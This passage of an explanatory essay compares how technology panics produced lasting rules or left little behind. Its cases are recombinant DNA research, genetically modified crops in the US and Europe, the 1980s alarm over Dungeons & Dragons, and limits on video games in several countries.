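The Guidelines now cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, including projects the institution funds itself. Local review committees remain and include members from outside the institution. The rules therefore meet the 20-year test, though they are a condition of funding rather than a statute and are much milder than in 1976.

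Companies without NIH money face legal limits mostly where a city imposes them. Cambridge extended its ordinance in 1981, when private firms were taking an interest in the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that Vellucci worried about red ants, fruit flies and fleas as well as rats during the council's debate. The later text, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), requires laboratories to get a permit and renew it every year, and bans work at the highest containment level. If the NIH abolishes its Guidelines, their last version will stay in force in Cambridge.

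Officials still enforce the ordinance. The Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for its September meeting listed inspections of new laboratories, including two floors used by the drug company AstraZeneca. In Boston, laboratories need an annual permit for recombinant DNA work at biosafety level 2 or higher, out of four levels, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. Neighbouring Watertown requires companies to follow the latest NIH Guidelines. Such local rules evidently did not drive companies away, since the Boston area has one of the largest biotechnology industries in the world.

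### Modified crops in America and Europe

In 1986 the United States decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws. The agriculture department would check whether a modified plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would handle plants that made their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food. In 1992 the FDA announced that food from modified plants needed no special approval if it was substantially the same as other food. Farmers began planting modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and these varieties now cover more than 90% of the American land planted with the two crops. A labelling requirement took full effect in 2022, but it does not restrict what farmers may grow.

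By contrast, the European Community's 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms regulated plants by the method used to make them, whatever their traits. A company needed consent before selling such a plant, and other member states could object.

The European alarm came after the directive. After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of American modified soya arrived that autumn. Approvals stopped in October 1998, and the following June five governments, led by France and Denmark, said they would block new ones until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. A World Trade Organization panel later found that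 the halt had caused undue delay.

The rules adopted during the halt stayed in force after it ended. A 2001 directive limited each consent to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after release. Laws passed in 2003 added labelling and tracing requirements, and since 2015 countries have been able to ban the cultivation of even approved crops. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, still grows commercially in the European Union, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its livestock, so the rules have restricted the growing of modified crops much more than their use in the food chain.

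In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law also covered plants made by newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. Approval under that law could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026).

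The new law passed on 17 June 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. It splits edited plants into two categories, which the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes:

- **Category 1** plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They escape most of the old rules, but seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify.
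- **Category 2** plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, and governments may ban their cultivation.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the law offers no easier route for edited farm animals or microbes. The law also leaves the restrictions on older modified crops in place. Even GMWatch's *Review 606*, a campaign newsletter critical of the reform, acknowledges that the industry has not managed to roll them back. The European rules therefore pass the 20-year test comfortably, and officials enforce them.

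Europe ended up with much stricter rules on genetically modified crops than the United States. Mad cow disease helps to explain why Europeans distrusted official assurances about food in the late 1990s, but the crop rules have outlasted the fear of beef. The legal starting point explains more. A modified crop is illegal in Europe until officials approve it, so divided or reluctant governments can keep it out by failing to act. In the United States, a deadlock would have let farmers keep growing the crops. Timing reinforced this difference. By 1999 about half of American soybeans were modified, and farmers and seed companies had a strong interest in keeping them, while Europe had few such growers to defend the technology.

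A general European dislike of genetic engineering is a weaker explanation, because laboratory work with modified microbes never suffered a comparable halt. A separate European directive covered that work from 1990 and graded containment by risk, much as the NIH did.

### Was it a moral panic?

The recombinant DNA episode was a technology panic, but it fits the sociologists' narrower idea of a moral panic less well. The Scientist's *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* stresses that the molecular biologists leading the research began the debate, which spread to the public within a year. In Cohen's sequence, experts diagnose the alarm after it has begun, but here they started it, with a cautious letter in which they admitted how little they knew.

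Newspapers that had ignored the subject ran frightening headlines after Asilomar, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In March 1977, protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, chanting "We shall not be cloned." Cloning people had nothing to do with the hazards in Berg's letter. Some of the reaction went beyond anything the scientists had warned of, but the rules came mostly from more sober concerns. The NIH started work on its rules before the protests, and Cambridge's citizens wrote theirs after months of study.

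### Asilomar at fifty

The oldest complaint about Asilomar is that its organisers left too much out. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with the safety of the new tools, "the means, not the ends", and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Cobb adds two omissions that look worse in hindsight. The participants did not discuss biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme and members of its delegation were involved in it. They also did not discuss money, although a few weeks earlier Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving if the patent application had become public.

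Hurlbut (2025) argues more broadly in *Taking responsibility* that scientists won public acquiescence and autonomy for a while by governing themselves, but in the end "engendered reactive distrust". The history of modified crops doesn't support this very well. The backlash against modified food was far stronger in Britain than in the United States, even though American scientists had regulated themselves more fully. The British government put trade unionists and public representatives on its advisory group in 1976 and required laboratories to report their experiments from 1978.

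Defenders of the 1975 meeting can reply that it worked because it was narrow. The National Library of Medicine credits the pause and the common rules with calming the public and letting research move safely ahead. A second meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, was a rough test of a broader approach. Its organisers invited 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and a fifth of those attending were young researchers. Cobb reports that the participants debated subjects from bioweapons to the ownership of genetic resources and could not agree on a joint statement. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of them.

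The 2025 meeting had a wider membership, but participants did not debate gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population, or the editing of human embryos. They barely discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had explicitly raised the subject.

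## Why did the alarm over Dungeons & Dragons leave so little?

Dungeons & Dragons, which Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson created in 1974, is a game of shared storytelling. One player, the Dungeon Master, describes an imaginary world of monsters and treasure, and the others decide what their characters do in it. Players roll dice to determine whether a sword blow lands. By early 1985 the game's publisher, the Wisconsin company TSR, put the number of players at nearly 4 million, most of them aged 10 to 24.

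In the 1980s a loose network of American parents, conservative Christians and opponents of television violence blamed Dungeons & Dragons for suicides, murders and devil worship. They got plenty of television coverage, but neither Congress nor any federal agency restricted the game, and its publishers never adopted anything like the Comics Code.

### Two deaths and a television report

In August 1979 James Dallas Egbert, a gifted 16-year-old student at Michigan State University, went into the steam tunnels under the campus to kill himself. The attempt failed, and he hid for about a month. While he was missing, his parents hired a private detective, William Dear, who learned that Egbert played Dungeons & Dragons and heard rumours that students acted out the game in the tunnels. Newspapers spread the theory that Egbert had got lost while playing. He killed himself a year later.

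According to DMDavid's *The Media Furor that Introduced the "Bizarre Intellectual Game"*, Dear told a press conference that the disappearance had nothing to do with the game, though he still called the game unhealthy. His 1984 book also rejected the link. But the tunnel story survived. Rona Jaffe based her 1981 novel *Mazes and Monsters* on it, and the novel became a television film starring Tom Hanks. In January 1985, Witt's Chicago Tribune article *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* still described Egbert as playing in the tunnels.

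Patricia Pulling of Virginia became the game's best-known opponent. Her 16-year-old son Irving shot himself in June 1982, and she believed that a curse on his character in a game at his high school had driven him to it. She founded Bothered About Dungeons & Dragons (BADD) and allied with Thomas Radecki, a psychiatrist who chaired the National Coalition on Television Violence. Both appeared in September 1985 on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where the presenter, Ed Bradley, told viewers that many adults thought the game was "connected to a number of suicides and murders", according to the National Library of Scotland's *How a game of make-believe became a youth crisis in America*.

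The talk of devil worship drew on a wider fear. From 1980 Americans made thousands of allegations, none substantiated, that secret satanic cults were abusing children. Pulling told police that cults recruited teenagers through fantasy games, heavy metal music and occult films. *Demons & Devils*, an undergraduate thesis by Wilson (2019), argues that parents were also worried about drugs, sexually explicit songs and teenage suicide, so even people with no interest in the occult were ready to listen.

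### What the campaigners asked for

In January 1985, BADD and Radecki's coalition asked the Federal Trade Commission to require a warning on the cover of every Dungeons & Dragons book. The warning would have stated that the game had caused suicides and murders, according to Scheele's *Press Release from Washington*. They also wanted warnings with CBS's Saturday-morning Dungeons & Dragons cartoon. The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which rejected it, according to a timeline in The Escapist. TSR already printed its own caution, a half-page that Witt found in the 1983 beginners' manual under the heading "Players are not characters!"

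The campaigners did better with schools. *Controversial Game Retains Its Backers* (Hooper, 1985) reported that districts in a few states had barred the game. BADD argued to school boards that the game was witchcraft, that witchcraft was a religion, and that public schools could not impose a religion.

The best-known dispute, in Putnam, Connecticut, did not end in a ban, although Wilson lists it as a ban. A 13-year-old player, Roland Cartier, killed himself there in April 1985, and a local Christian group petitioned the school board to stop the high school offering the game. The board refused twice. Roland's mother wrote to the local newspapers that no game had caused his death, and accused the campaigners of using his death for their own purposes. The high school's games sessions stopped that autumn because no teacher volunteered to run them and few students seemed interested.

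Campaigners also wanted courts to rule that the game caused deaths. Pulling sued the principal of her son's school, but a judge dismissed the case in October 1983, and a suit against TSR failed the next year. The most important ruling came in a suit by Sheila Watters, a Kentucky mother whose son, Johnny Burnett, had shot himself after playing for years. She argued that TSR should not have sold the game to "mentally fragile" people, or should at least have warned them.

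Watters lost twice, for different reasons. In 1989 Chief Judge Johnstone held that the First Amendment protected TSR from liability for the game's content. He noted that Watters blamed five years of play, which was unlike speech that incites immediate violence. In *Watters v. TSR, Inc* (1990), Nelson, writing for the appeals court, avoided the constitutional question and ruled that TSR had not been negligent under Kentucky law. He reasoned that TSR could not check every buyer's mental health, and that if the boy's own mother had not foreseen his suicide, there was no reason to think the company could have.

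Blaming the game did not help defendants in criminal trials either. Pulling singled out three murder trials among those where she said she had explained the game to juries. According to Stackpole's *The Pulling Report* (1990), all three defendants were convicted and sentenced to death or life without parole.

### How many suicides should anyone have expected?

The campaign relied on a growing list of deaths. The National Coalition on Television Violence's *Dungeons & Dragons Game Linked to 9 Suicides and Murders* listed nine suicides and three homicides between 1979 and 1984. By the time of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Radecki's total had reached 28.

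Such a list means little without an estimate of how many players would have killed themselves anyway. A reply to *60 Minutes*, reprinted in Retroist's *Dungeons & Dragons Saves Lives*, supplies the figures for one:

1. Of about 40 million young Americans, 3 million played the game, or 7.5%.
2. About 5,000 young Americans killed themselves in a year. If players were no more or less likely to do so than anyone else, they would have accounted for 7.5% of those deaths, or 375.
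3. The campaigners knew of 12.

James Zimring, a pathologist, makes a similar comparison in the University of Virginia's *Dungeons & Dragons and Burgers*. He puts the expected number of suicides at about 360 a year. Over five years that comes to 1,800, compared with the campaigners' 28 cases, some of which were murders.

The estimate of 375 is rough. The figure of 5,000 is close to the annual number of suicides among people aged 15 to 24, and many players were younger, at ages when suicide is rarer. But even if the true figure was only 100, a list of 12 deaths gives no reason to suspect the game.

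Some of the game's defenders read too much into these numbers. The reply to *60 Minutes* concluded that players were 96% less likely than other teenagers to kill themselves. *Dungeons and Dragons (TM) and Other Fantasy Role Games* even suggested promoting the game "as a public health measure". Both assumed that the campaigners had found every player who had killed themselves, but the campaigners had mostly collected newspaper cuttings, and nobody had checked whether the other 4,988 young people played. The comparison therefore shows that the list was worthless as evidence, but not that the game was harmless. If the game had doubled the risk of suicide, players would have made up about 700 of the 5,000 deaths, or one in seven, which coroners might well have noticed but a list of cuttings could not have revealed.

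Witt reported in 1985 that no scientific study had linked the game to violence or suicide, and later research found no link either. Armando Simon found in 1987 that people who had played for longer were no less emotionally stable. Suzanne Abyeta and James Forest found that players committed fewer crimes than average for their age. *Comment on Leeds (1995)* (1999), by a defender of the games, lists several more studies that found no support for claims of harm.

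These studies are better evidence about ordinary players than about suicide. At the rate in the calculation above, a researcher would have to follow 8,000 players for a year to expect one death. Hooper describes a survey with the same problem. A California association for gifted children heard from 82% of its 3,900 members and found no family that had had trouble with the game. The association also supported the game, and its members may have shared that view.

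### What remained

TSR itself made the most visible concession when it dropped the words "demon" and "devil" from the 1989 edition and renamed the creatures "tanar'ri" and "baatezu". Wizards of the Coast, which bought TSR in 1997, soon began to restore the old names, and the 2000 edition used them freely. The change lasted about a decade, so it fails the 20-year test, and it applied to one company's products rather than serving as an industry code.

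The school bans were scattered and applied only on school premises. Children could still play at home, and in Putnam they had played in the town library.

A stricter ban came long after the alarm had faded. In November 2004 an anonymous letter warned Bruce Muraski, the gang specialist at Waupun prison in Wisconsin, that four inmates were forming a Dungeons & Dragons gang. Staff searched the cell of one of them, Kevin Singer, and took 21 books, 14 magazines and a 96-page manuscript for a game world he had designed. The prison then banned all fantasy games. Muraski argued that players follow a Dungeon Master much as gang members follow a leader, and that the game encouraged an obsession with escape.

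Singer sued and produced 15 sworn statements, 11 of them from inmates who had never heard of violence or gang activity connected with the game. The officials conceded that it had never led to gang behaviour, but they won because courts uphold a prison rule if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim such as security. Tinder explained in *Kevin Singer v. Richard Raemisch, et al* (2010) that the officials needed only a rational belief that the game could lead to gangs in future. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, "almost anything goes" under such a test.

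Tinder also relied on old claims about the game. He cited *Watters* as evidence that the game could make a player lose touch with reality, but that was the mother's allegation, and she had lost the case. Still, the ban restricted only the inmates of one prison and arose from a worry about gangs nearly twenty years after the alarm peaked, so it is hard to count as a lasting effect of the panic.

### Why so little lasted

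Dungeons & Dragons had a much smaller audience than comics had in the 1950s. Most parents in 1985 had no player in the house and little reason to press a legislator about the game. This probably weakened the campaign, but an activity with few participants can still face lasting rules. Far fewer people worked with recombinant DNA, and the restrictions on that work have lasted.

The lack of a point of control matters more. A biologist needed a grant and a comic-book publisher needed wholesalers, but a group of friends with one set of rulebooks could play for years without buying anything else or asking anyone's permission. TSR was the obvious company to press, and it did give way to complaints about demons, but it had no commercial reason to go much further. Its sales rose from $2.3 million in 1979 to $8.7 million in 1980, after the Egbert case made the game famous, and booksellers near San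 Francisco told Hooper's source that the publicity of 1985 had made it more popular still. Grognardia's *What If the Satanic Panic Had Never Happened?* (2025) points out that how much the controversy helped is disputed. A new game might have grown quickly without it. But there is little sign of the collapse in sales that would have forced TSR to bargain.

A campaign against explicit song lyrics peaked in the same month as the *60 Minutes* report and appealed to many of the same fears, but it had a more lasting effect. The Parents Music Resource Center, whose founders included Tipper Gore, the wife of Senator Al Gore, obtained a Senate hearing in September 1985. The record industry's trade association agreed to put warning labels on albums, and the labels are still in use.

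Wilson attributes the difference mainly to political connections. He found no sign that BADD had lobbied Congress, and the folder on the game in Senator Bob Dole's archive held only a newspaper cutting and an advertisement. One senator's files are weak evidence about Congress as a whole, but the hearing shows what access could achieve. The music campaigners could also bargain with a trade association whose members sold most of the country's records. Gore's support alone was not enough to get the game labelled, even though her 1987 book, according to The Escapist, described Dungeons & Dragons as an occult fad and gave readers BADD's contact details.

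Regulators had turned down the request for labels years before the *Watters* rulings, so the failed lawsuits explain less than they seem to. The rulings did remove the threat of damages, which might otherwise have pushed TSR to add warnings voluntarily.

Pulling was also discredited late. Michael Stackpole, a game designer with an obvious interest, published his attack on her in 1990. He showed that she had reprinted a newspaper story about another boy's suicide with its paragraphs rearranged so that it ended with a police chief blaming role-playing games. She had also cut a *Washington Post* article about her son before the part where a classmate said he had problems unrelated to the game. Pulling had estimated that 8% of people in the Richmond area were involved in satanism by adding 4% of teenagers to 4% of adults.

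Wertham's evidence was also bad, but it was exposed only decades after the comics publishers had given in. Pulling's critics discredited her before she had won any lasting restrictions. She left BADD in 1990, and the group faded as belief in satanic cults declined and parents began to worry about violent video games instead.

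## Why do limits on video games differ so much between countries?

Video games, unlike Dungeons & Dragons, gave governments several places to impose limits. Arcades need premises and licences, a few companies make all the major consoles, and online games run on servers that can block players. Governments used these opportunities in very different ways. American courts struck down laws against selling violent games to children, so the main national limit there is an industry rating system. Germany made age ratings legally binding. South Korea and China both restricted the hours when children could play, but South Korea ended its restrictions after ten years, while China tightened its own.

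### Pinball as gambling

The pinball machines of the 1930s had no flippers, so players had little control over the ball once they launched it, and some bars paid out winnings. New York's mayor, Fiorello LaGuardia, came to office on an anti-gangster platform, according to Mental Floss' *How Pearl Harbor Led to a War on Pinball*, and he treated pinball as a racket. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, he also argued that the metal should go into "arms and bullets". The city council banned the machines from public places on 21 January 1942, and police seized 2,000 of them in raids on candy stores, bars and bowling alleys, according to *That Time America Outlawed Pinball*. Los Angeles had banned pinball in 1939, and many other cities did the same.

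Flippers arrived in 1947 and turned pinball into a game of skill. This removed the best argument for New York's ban, then five years old, but the city kept it for another 29 years. In April 1976 Roger Sharpe, a 28-year-old magazine editor, played a machine in front of council members, told them which lane the ball would go down, and sent it there. The city legalised pinball that year. The ban had lasted 34 years, so it passes the 20-year test.

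### From *Death Race* to the arcades

The first alarm over a video game also came in 1976. In *Death Race*, an arcade game by the Californian company Exidy, players steered a car into stick figures called gremlins, which turned into tombstones. Kocurek's *The Agony and the Exidy* traces the controversy to an Associated Press reporter in Seattle who asked whether the game was suitable for children. Gerald Driessen, a psychologist at the National Safety Council, told the *New York Times* that television violence was passive but that a player was "no longer just a spectator". California made much the same argument in the Supreme Court 34 years later.

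Other games of 1976 let players shoot cowboys or bomb ships, and hardly anyone objected. Kocurek thinks this was because people already accepted stories about soldiers and gunfighters, whereas *Death Race* took its name from a film about running down pedestrians for points.

No national restriction followed the coverage of Exidy's *Death Race*. Some arcades removed the game, but others ordered it, according to the Video Game History Foundation's *The Media vs. Death Race*. Exidy's general manager said the coverage had increased sales, and another executive later recalled that the company had built more than ten times as many machines as it had first planned. Exidy stopped making the game in 1977.

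Public concern then moved from particular games to arcades, as parents and officials worried about truancy, noise and wasted money. Towns already had gambling, licensing and curfew laws for pinball machines and pool halls, and Dobb describes how they applied similar laws to *Pac-Man* and *Space Invaders*.

Arcade owners sued, with mixed results. Since 1973, Mesquite, a suburb of Dallas, had barred under-17s from playing coin-operated games without a parent. According to Heard (1981), the dispute began when the chain Aladdin's Castle proposed an arcade in a shopping mall. The Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled against the age limit in 1980. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question and asked the Fifth Circuit to clarify whether it had relied on Texas law. The Fifth Circuit left its ruling in place in *Aladdin's Castle,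 Inc. v. City of Mesquite* (1983).

Limits on the number and location of machines held up better in court. New York City allowed most businesses up to four games and classed any business with five or more as an arcade, which zoning rules kept out of most neighbourhoods. In *America's Best Family Showplace v. City of New York* (1982), a federal district court ruled against a restaurant owner in Queens who wanted to open with games built into forty dining tables. Judge Joseph McLaughlin held that a video game, like chess or baseball, was "pure entertainment with no informational element" and therefore not protected speech. He found the city's concern about noise and congestion reason enough to restrict the games.

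The town of Marshfield, Massachusetts, went furthest. In June 1982 its voters banned coin-operated games from businesses altogether, after a retired narcotics agent proposed the ban. In *Marshfield Family Skateland, Inc. v. Marshfield* (1983), the judges of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court watched a videotape of five games and concluded that they were only "technologically advanced pinball machines". They added that later games might communicate enough to deserve protection as speech.

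Marshfield's voters refused to lift the ban in 1994 and 2011. They lifted it in 2014, by 203 votes to 175, according to Engadget's *Massachusetts town lifts 32-year ban on arcade games* (2014). The ban passes the 20-year test, but it never applied to games at home, where most children had long been playing.

### How American ratings got their force

By 1993 home consoles could show much more realistic violence. In *Mortal Kombat* a winning player could tear out an opponent's heart, and *Night Trap* used filmed actors in a story about attacks on young women at a slumber party. Senator Joseph Lieberman held a press conference and a hearing about such games that December. According to Mental Floss, he would have preferred a ban but saw that the First Amendment was an obstacle, so he demanded ratings. Superjump's *An Explosive Showdown* reports that he and Senator Herb Kohl sponsored a bill to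 create a rating council if the industry failed to act.

The console maker Sega had started labelling its own games a few months earlier. In 1994 the publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), whose main ratings today are Everyone, Teen, Mature (17 and over) and Adults Only. No law requires games to be rated, but every console maker does, as do some shops and online stores, according to the ESRB. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft also refuse Adults Only games, and so do most shops, according to Game Developer. An Adults Only rating is therefore almost a ban on consoles, and publishers usually cut content from a game to avoid it.

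In July 2005 the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) changed the rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from Mature to Adults Only because players had found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene. Large retailers stopped selling the game until the publisher produced a version without the scene. The ESRB says it can also fine publishers up to $1 million for breaking its rules. Retailers in its council promise to refuse Mature games to under-17s who lack a parent's permission, and they accept two mystery-shopper audits a year.

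Shops took years to enforce the ratings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 to buy games rated Mature on their own. In 2003, 69% succeeded. The share fell to 42% in a later survey, about 20% in the FTC (2009) report to Congress, and 13% in a 2012 survey. That 13% was the lowest for any medium in the survey, compared with 47% for albums with a warning label.

These tests covered shops, but most players now download their games. Steam, the largest store for computer games, does not require an ESRB rating. In a 2025 survey that the board cites, 77% of parents whose children play games said they regularly check ratings before buying, but parents may overstate how careful they are. The ratings pass the 20-year test as an industry code, but they have much more force on consoles than on computers.

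### The state bans and *Brown*

The Columbine school shooting of 1999 revived the alarm because the killers had played *Doom*, a game about shooting demons. Burton (2026) places Columbine last in a series of scares that began with *Death Race*. Indianapolis restricted children's access to violent arcade games in 2000, but an appeals court blocked the ordinance the next year. Hudson recounts that Judge Richard Posner called the city's claim of harm "implausible, at best wildly speculative". St. Louis County, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana also passed restrictions and lost in court.

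California's 2005 law banned selling or renting violent games to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the box. Sellers faced a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the violence was patently offensive, appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" and left the game without serious value for minors. Legislators borrowed this wording from obscenity law, hoping courts would treat violent material like sexual material. The law never took effect because the industry sued first.

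In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that the First Amendment protects games because they tell stories and convey ideas, as books and films do. He wrote that California could not extend the obscenity exception to cover violence, and that legislatures cannot create new exceptions. He also found that interactivity made no difference, since children had long read books in which they chose the plot.

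California's law therefore had to survive strict scrutiny, and Scalia found that it failed at each step:

- **The harm.** California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. It relied mainly on the psychologist Craig Anderson, whose studies were mostly correlational. The effects were small, such as children feeling more aggressive for a few minutes after playing. In one study, players were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that television violence had effects of about the same size, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons and even a picture of a gun had such effects too.
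- **Too narrow.** The law ignored cartoons and other violent media. It also let a child have any game that a parent, aunt or uncle approved, which made little sense if the games were dangerous.
- **Too broad.** It forbade sales to children whose parents did not mind.
- **Not needed.** The ESRB ratings already let concerned parents control what their children bought, and closing the small remaining gap was not a compelling interest.

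The campaign of 1993 led publishers to adopt ratings under the threat of legislation, and those ratings later helped them defeat such legislation.

Scalia's history is less convincing. He wrote that the United States had no tradition of specially restricting children's access to depictions of violence, citing Congress's decision not to restrict comics and the New York governor's veto of a comics bill. He did not mention that some states had passed comics laws, including some that applied only to sales to minors, though courts had overturned the most ambitious.

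Samuel Alito and the chief justice, John Roberts, agreed only that California's definition was too vague. Alito thought the majority was too quick to treat games like books, because a new technology "may have important societal implications that will become apparent only with time". Clarence Thomas and Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law. Breyer read the research himself, could not say which side was right, and took that as a reason to defer to the legislature. For the majority, the same uncertainty was enough to strike down the law, because the state had to prove its case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) thought the case mattered most for this heavy burden of proof and for its protection of new media in general.

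### Do violent games make players aggressive?

Psychologists have argued for decades, in two camps, over whether violent games make players more aggressive. In 2010 Anderson and colleagues pooled 136 papers and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson, the best-known sceptic, pooled 101 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.06. Violent games would account for nearly 4% of the variation in aggression by Anderson's figure, and less than half of 1% by Ferguson's.

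Much of the gap comes from which studies and statistical controls researchers accept. When Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and adjusted for journals' preference for positive results, they found that violent games had a very small effect on behaviour in the experiments. Boys also play more violent games than girls and get into more fights, so a study that doesn't control for sex will find a link between games and fighting even if the games have no effect. Many experiments measure aggression by how loud a blast of noise a player gives a stranger, and it is unclear how well this predicts physical violence.

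The best evidence comes from studies that follow the same children over time and account for how aggressive they were at the start. Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 such studies in 2018, with more than 17,000 participants, and found an effect on physical aggression of about 0.11, or 0.08 with further controls. In 2020 a group that included Ferguson pooled 28 long-term studies and found an effect of 0.06. The two sides now nearly agree on the size of the effect, but they disagree about whether it is real, since an overlooked trait or a poor questionnaire could produce an effect that small, and whether a real effect of that size would matter.

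Two careful studies support the sceptics. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published their plan of analysis before examining data on about 1,000 British teenagers. They rated the games' violence using official ratings, asked carers about the teenagers' behaviour, and found no link between the two. Simone Kühn and colleagues had adults play *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months and found no rise in aggression, but their sample was too small to rule out an effect size of 0.06.

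In 2020 the American Psychological Association concluded that violent games have a small but reliable link to behavior such as yelling and pushing, but that the evidence does not support blaming them for violent crime. That is still a fair reading in 2026, but politicians still raise the question of crime. In September 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said video games needed study as one possible cause of mass shootings.

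### Germany's binding ratings

In April 2002 a former pupil who played shooting games murdered 16 people at a school in Erfurt, Germany. Parliament was already revising the country's youth-protection law and passed the new version within two months. Since April 2003 age ratings for games on discs and cartridges have been legally binding. An industry-funded body, the USK, examines each game, and a representative of the state governments issues a rating from 0 to 18. A shop that sells a game to a child below the rated age can be fined up to €50,000.

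In Germany, a federal board can place an unrated game on an index, which bars shops from displaying or advertising it where children can see it. The index dates from the 1950s, when people were worried about printed matter. *Doom* was on it from 1994 to 2011.

Germany's constitution protects free expression but names the protection of young people as one of the grounds for limiting it, so German courts have no reason to strike down such a law the way the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's. The binding ratings pass the 20-year test, and a 2021 reform extended the law to large online platforms.

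### South Korea's midnight shutdown

South Koreans worried more about addiction than about violence. In 2010 a court convicted a couple whose baby had starved while they spent their nights in an internet café, raising a virtual child in an online game. From November 2011 game companies had to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., and they identified children by the national registration number that each player entered when signing up.

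Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the law had given teenagers only about a minute and a half more sleep a night. Jiyun Choi and colleagues, who used national surveys of adolescents, found no meaningful lasting reduction in internet use. Children could get around the law by entering a parent's ID number, and age limits on social media have a similar problem. The law also did not cover phones, where children were increasingly playing.

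South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the shutdown law, a gaming curfew for children, in 2014. The law had an absurd result in 2021, when Microsoft changed the account system for *Minecraft* and restricted the game to adults in South Korea rather than build a separate curfew for the country. The government announced that August that it would end the shutdown. Parliament voted for repeal in November, and the law lapsed on 1 January 2022. Parents can still ask companies to limit their children's hours.

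### China's three hours a week

China banned the sale of game consoles in 2000 and lifted the ban in 2015, so it did not last long enough to pass the 20-year test. During the ban, players used computers and phones instead. In November 2019 the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, barred them from playing after 10 p.m., and capped their spending. From September 2021 they could play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which usually comes to three hours a week.

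The evidence on compliance is mixed. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, said that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But a child playing on a grandparent's account counts as an adult in such figures. In a 2022 survey by the research firm Niko Partners, 29% of young players admitted to playing more than three hours a week.

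David Zendle and colleagues analysed seven billion hours of play from before and after China's 2019 limits, rather than relying on what companies or children reported. They found no fall in heavy play, which they defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week. However, their data did not show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a drop among children. They also did not test the much stricter rules of 2021. Those rules probably reduced children's play, though by less than Tencent's figures suggest.

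### Loot boxes in Europe

A loot box is a bundle of random items that a player buys without knowing what is inside, such as a pack of footballers for a virtual team. Several studies have found that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. It is unclear whether loot boxes cause such problems or attract people who already have them.

In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes in several popular games were illegal under a 1999 gambling law. The next year, Electronic Arts stopped selling the in-game currency that players in Belgium used to buy packs in its football games. But when Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in 2022, 82 still had loot boxes. The regulator could press a few large publishers but had no practical way to inspect thousands of phone games.

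The Netherlands also tried to apply gambling law to loot boxes. Its regulator fined Electronic Arts €10 million over the packs in its football game, but the country's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2022 because it regarded the packs as part of the game, not as a separate game of chance. Germany has used age ratings instead. Since 2023 its ratings body, the USK, has taken pressure to spend money into account. It rated that year's edition of the football game 12, while the previous edition had been rated suitable for all ages. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on loot boxes in games that minors can play, in a non-binding resolution.

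### Which limits lasted

| Limit | In force | 20-year test |
|---|---|---|
| New York's pinball ban | 1942–1976 | Passed |
| Marshfield's arcade ban | 1982–2014 | Passed, in one town |
| American game ratings | Since 1994 | Passed, as an industry code |
| American bans on selling violent games to minors | Blocked by courts, 2001–2011 | Failed |
| China's console ban | 2000–2015 | Failed |
| Germany's binding age ratings | Since 2003 | Passed |
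| South Korea's night-time shutdown | 2011–2021 (repeal took effect in 2022) | Failed |
| China's limits on playing time | Since 2019, stricter since 2021 | Too recent |
| Belgium's action against loot boxes | Since 2018 | Too recent |

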